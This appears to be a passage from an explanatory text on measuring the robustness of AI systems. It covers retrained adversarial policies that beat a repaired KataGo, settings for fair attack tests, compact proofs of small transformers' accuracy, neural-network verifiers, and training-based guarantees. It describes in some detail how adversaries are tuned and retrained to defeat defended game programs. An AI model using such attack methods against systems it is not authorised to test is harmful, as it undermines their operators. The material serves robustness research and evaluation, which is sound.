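The 0.9% in the second row is the win rate $p$ at which 400 straight losses would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{400}=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.009$$

So the original attack would almost certainly win fewer than one game in a hundred at 1,600 visits. But the retrained attack won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits, even though KataGo was searching more than twice as much. The 0.9% limit was correct for the original attack but did not apply to retrained versions. Playing 4,000 games instead of 400 would have lowered the limit to about 0.09% without helping to predict the effect of retraining.

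### Rules for a fair test

The first requirement is to train the attacker against the repaired program. Researchers knew this before the work on Go. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) describes similar attacks in simulated robot games, where the adversary won by confusing its opponent. Training the opponent against that adversary stopped it, but a retrained adversary won by tripping the opponent. This second test showed that the defence had failed, although it had removed one way of winning.

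An attack tuned to one program may work poorly against another. After retraining, the cyclic adversary won 56% of its games against the undefended KataGo, down from 97%. It won 13% at 4,096 visits against a network that came from the same KataGo training run but had a different design.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, September 2026) studied this problem more systematically. Its programs control simulated robots, and the attacker slightly falsifies what the program observes. The researchers trained one type of attack with 432 combinations of training settings against each of six defences, then compared the strongest 5% of combinations (about 22) for each defence. These lists had little overlap, measured by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across the two. Someone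 who tunes an attack on an old defence and reuses the settings on a new one is therefore likely to overestimate the new defence.

The type of attack mattered too. In a two-legged robot walking task, one defended program averaged 5,781 when not attacked. The strongest attack of one type lowered its average to 4,701, and the strongest of another type lowered it to 1,624, though scores varied widely between runs.

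Andam and colleagues also argue against averaging over all attackers. A program that failed catastrophically against some of the 432 attacks ranked first by both mean and median. A real attacker would choose one of those attacks, so the worst result, or the average of the worst few per cent, is a better measure. In Go, likewise, a tester should report the best adversary's result at each number of visits.

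The total was 2,328 attackers per program, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. Doing the same with KataGo would take too much computation to be practical. The smallest retraining run for a cyclic attack on one of KataGo's official networks took 293 V100-days, so 2,328 such runs would take about 680,000 V100-days, roughly 16 times the computation used to train the network under attack. Random robot attacks with 7 to 56 combinations of settings never beat the best attack from the full set, so a small sample can miss the strongest attack.

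If a test uses only a few attackers, they need to start from different points, because an adversary that gets stuck in training makes the program look safe. This happened in three of the nine rounds of training by Tseng and colleagues. Wang and colleagues found that their retrained attack did better when it continued from a run against an earlier repaired network than when they restarted the retraining with an opponent that used no search. A crash during the retraining also made the attack's win rate fall sharply before it recovered, so a test that ended during the drop would have made the repair look much better.

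A report of the test should also state how much computation the attacker used and whether it was still improving. Wang and colleagues stopped retraining their attacker because of a conference deadline, while its win rate was still rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation. They made a rough estimate by eye that it might pass 90% after about 10,000 V100-days, compared with the 1,155 they had used. A win rate that is still rising is a very different result from one that has levelled off at 47%.

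Finally, the tester should vary the number of search visits per move and play enough games. At one visit, the original attack still won 5.9% of games against the repaired network, which suggests a remaining weakness that the result at 1,600 visits doesn't show. But testing only without search would exaggerate the danger to the full program. An attack that loses all 50 games in a test could still have a true win rate of up to 7%.

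A program that passes such a test would take a lot of effort to beat with known methods, which may be all its users need. It could still lose to a method nobody has thought of.

### How an explanation can shorten a proof

An upper limit has to cover inputs nobody has tried. The simplest way to prove one is to check every input, which is possible only when there are few enough. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed how an explanation of a network can replace most of that checking.

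Each of 151 small transformers was trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can check every one. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of inputs correctly.

Each network has one layer with a single attention head, and the researchers could work out how it solves the task. The head gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. For example, if the two largest numbers are 33 and 30, the head gives 33 about $3.4^3$ (roughly 40) times the weight of 30, so the network answers 33.

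To turn this explanation into a proof, the researchers wrote a program that takes a network's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy. They proved that the bound holds for any weights, so a wrong explanation can make the guarantee weak but not false. The complete proof consists of that argument and a record of running the program on a particular network. The record makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so they measured length by the number of arithmetic operations.

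The explanation shortens the proof by reducing the number of cases. Because the head takes a weighted average, a mixture of small numbers can't push the network's output further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would if it filled all their positions. Suppose the largest number is 50 and the last is 30. If the network is right when the other two numbers are both 7 and when they are both 12, it's also right when one is 7 and the other is 12. The checking program therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It also reuses intermediate results.

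An even shorter proof uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. It groups all sufficiently small numbers together and assumes the worst case for the group.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped together | 2 million | 70.2% |
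| The same, with parts of the network bounded separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points looser. The third is another 16 times shorter, but its bound is a further 25 points looser. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all and found that shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds.

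The last row shows one way a guarantee becomes loose. Suppose two parts of a network add to the right answer's lead over its closest rival, and both depend on the same input number. For one value of that number they add 1 and 5, and for another they add 5 and 1. The lead is 6 either way. But a proof that finds the smallest contribution of each part separately can guarantee only 1 + 1 = 2, because it combines two cases that never occur together. The researchers reduced this loss by moving the predictable part of one contribution into the other before taking the minimum. This raised the average guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

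Whatever the explanation leaves out causes a similar loss. The main pattern in the attention weights is about 620 times as strong as the next, so a simplified network that keeps only the main pattern behaves almost the same. But the proof has to cover the worst case, in which the remainder always does as much harm as it could. When Gross and colleagues simplified several sets of weights separately, these worst-case errors multiplied. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the real error, so the guaranteed accuracy was too low to be useful.

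They call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them the main obstacle to larger proofs. In a real network, small errors often partly cancel, but a proof can't use this unless someone can explain why they cancel. The researchers suspect that many cases have no short explanation.

The tightness of a guarantee can also measure the quality of the explanation behind it. In one group of proofs that relied on the main attention pattern, networks where that pattern was more dominant tended to get higher guarantees for the same length of proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs partly because they measure both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

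### Proofs since 2024

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used this grading to settle a disagreement between two earlier teams over how small networks learn to combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed and tested their explanation on 100 networks trained with rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran about three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed no accuracy for any of the networks.

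The new explanation also guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks. When the researchers examined these failed proofs, they found that many of the networks didn't work the way they had described.

The researchers also took a network that an earlier team's explanation couldn't fit and repeated that team's interventions on it. The results still appeared to support the explanation. Changing activations can therefore appear to support a wrong explanation, so steering experiments in general call for caution. A weak guarantee isn't strong evidence against an explanation either, because researchers may have converted the explanation into a proof badly.

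Gross and colleagues had to design their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes automating this step with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activations at many layers with one shared set of features. The proof follows the error of that description from layer to layer. If $e_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, then

$$e_l\le K_l\,e_{l-1}+d_l$$

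where $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can magnify an existing error and $d_l$ is the new error it adds. Suppose each of 40 layers adds an error of 0.001. If no layer magnifies errors, the total is at most 0.04. If every layer can double them, the limit is about 1.1 billion. These numbers are made up, but they show why a guarantee for one layer may not extend to a deep network.

The method gave useful limits within single layers of a language model with 33 million parameters, but none for the whole model. Part of the error comes from features that act on the same unit at once. Penalising this overlap during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of the input to a unit from 30% to 80%, while the error in reconstructing the activations rose by 20%. The penalty should make proofs easier, though still not practical for large models.

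Neural network verifiers are programs that calculate limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) looked for circuits, small parts of an image classifier that reproduce the whole network's output. They ran each circuit and the full network side by side on the same input and used a verifier to calculate a limit on how much their outputs could differ.

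A circuit can match the network on every image that researchers test and still fail on an almost identical one. For networks that read handwritten digits, the usual method of testing circuits on sample images took 0.3 seconds per circuit, but only 19.2% of those circuits stayed faithful throughout a small region around the images. The verified method took about ten minutes, and all of its circuits stayed faithful throughout the region. They had 16 neurons on average, compared with 13 for the usual method.

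Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined the simplified replacements that researchers often use to read a language model's features. Lin and colleagues used a similar replacement to study Leela's hesitation over a mate in one. Ladner and Althoff used an attack to find inputs on which the replacement differed greatly from the original, which gave a lower limit on the worst error, and a verifier to prove an upper limit.

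In GPT-2, an older language model, both limits were higher in later layers, so the rise wasn't just a weakness of the verifier. Retraining one replacement with verification in mind lowered its upper limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when words were replaced with synonyms. The researchers attributed this to the model, which often changes its prediction after these substitutions. They also had to verify each layer separately, because verifiers can't yet handle the whole model.

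### From small networks to a Go program with search

Size is the most obvious difficulty. Gross and colleagues explained networks with one layer. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of layers, and nobody has explained how it judges even one type of fight.

A larger problem is that the proofs for these small networks guarantee only average accuracy. An opponent in Go chooses which positions arise, so a high average offers little protection against mistakes in rare positions, such as those with vulnerable loops.

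A guarantee for Go also needs a definition of the right answer. Anyone can say which of four numbers is largest, but no known formula determines whether a surrounded loop will live. Researchers could start with a narrower claim that exhaustive reading can check, such as that KataGo always saves a savable loop when the opponent threatens a forced capture within three moves. This would leave out the cyclic adversary's deepest traps, which can be eight or more moves long.

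Current verifiers are also poorly suited to Go positions. They usually check small, continuous changes to an input, such as slight changes of shade in an image. Two different Go positions differ by at least one whole stone, and one stone can close or break a loop. A region large enough to contain both positions would include boards with fractions of stones, and the proof would have to account for the network's output on those boards too.

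Search adds another step to the proof. Suppose researchers had proved that the policy network always gives the saving move a probability of at least 0.01. If the constant $\alpha$ in the search's selection rule is 1, the bonus for that move, while it remains untried, is at least $0.01\sqrt{S(x)-1}$, where $S(x)$ counts the visits (positions examined) so far. If position values lie between 0 and 1, a bonus above 1 outweighs any difference in value, and the bonus is certain to reach that level after about 10,000 visits. By then nearly all the visits will have gone to other moves, whose bonuses are small, so the search must try the saving move around then.

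Even if the search tries the saving move, the program will play it only if the value estimates after it are good enough compared with those after rival moves. The search calculates those estimates from positions further down the tree, so the proof would also have to bound the value network's errors in all those positions. KataGo's actual search has further rules that the proof would need to include. A sensible starting point would be KataGo at one visit, where the move depends on a single evaluation, though a guarantee for that setting wouldn't automatically hold with search.

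### Guarantees without interpretability

Some guarantees don't depend on understanding the network at all. The rule against passing too early provides one, though it covers only that mistake.

For small games, a computer can calculate exploitability exactly. If the program always plays the same move in the same position, only the opponent has choices. The computer works backwards from the ends of the possible games and picks the best move at each of the opponent's turns. In a game where each side makes five moves with ten options each, there are ten billion ways to play, but only 100,000 against a fixed program. This method finds every weakness without explaining how the program works.

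The method quickly becomes impossible on larger boards. There are at most $3^{25}$ ways to fill a 5×5 board with black stones, white stones and empty points, or about 850 billion. For 11×11 the figure is about $5\times10^{57}$. Solving a tiny board wouldn't settle the question about loops, because the board has little room for large ones.

Another approach is to prove something about the training method. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, considered an attacker who controls a program's opponent only some of the time. They first proved a limit on the damage. If the attacker takes over each move with probability $\epsilon$, the program's expected total reward changes by at most

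$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 100. An attacker who controls one move in a thousand can then cost the program at most 20. For one move in a hundred the limit is 200, more than the program could ever lose, so it's no longer a guarantee of anything. In Go, the attacker chooses every move.

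Liu and colleagues also proved that a form of adversarial training converges to the most robust policy, meaning the one that does best against whichever opponent is hardest for it. The method trains the program and the attacker at different speeds, which prevents the program from fitting to one attack. It produced less exploitable programs than self-play or ordinary adversarial training did in a simple form of poker and in wrestling between simulated robots.

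This is a stronger result than defeating any list of attacks, but it concerns what the training approaches in the long run. The most robust policy may still have weaknesses, and a real training run may stop well short of it. Anyone who trained a Go program this way would still need to measure how exploitable the finished network was, and testing it with more attacks would again give only a lower limit on its exploitability.
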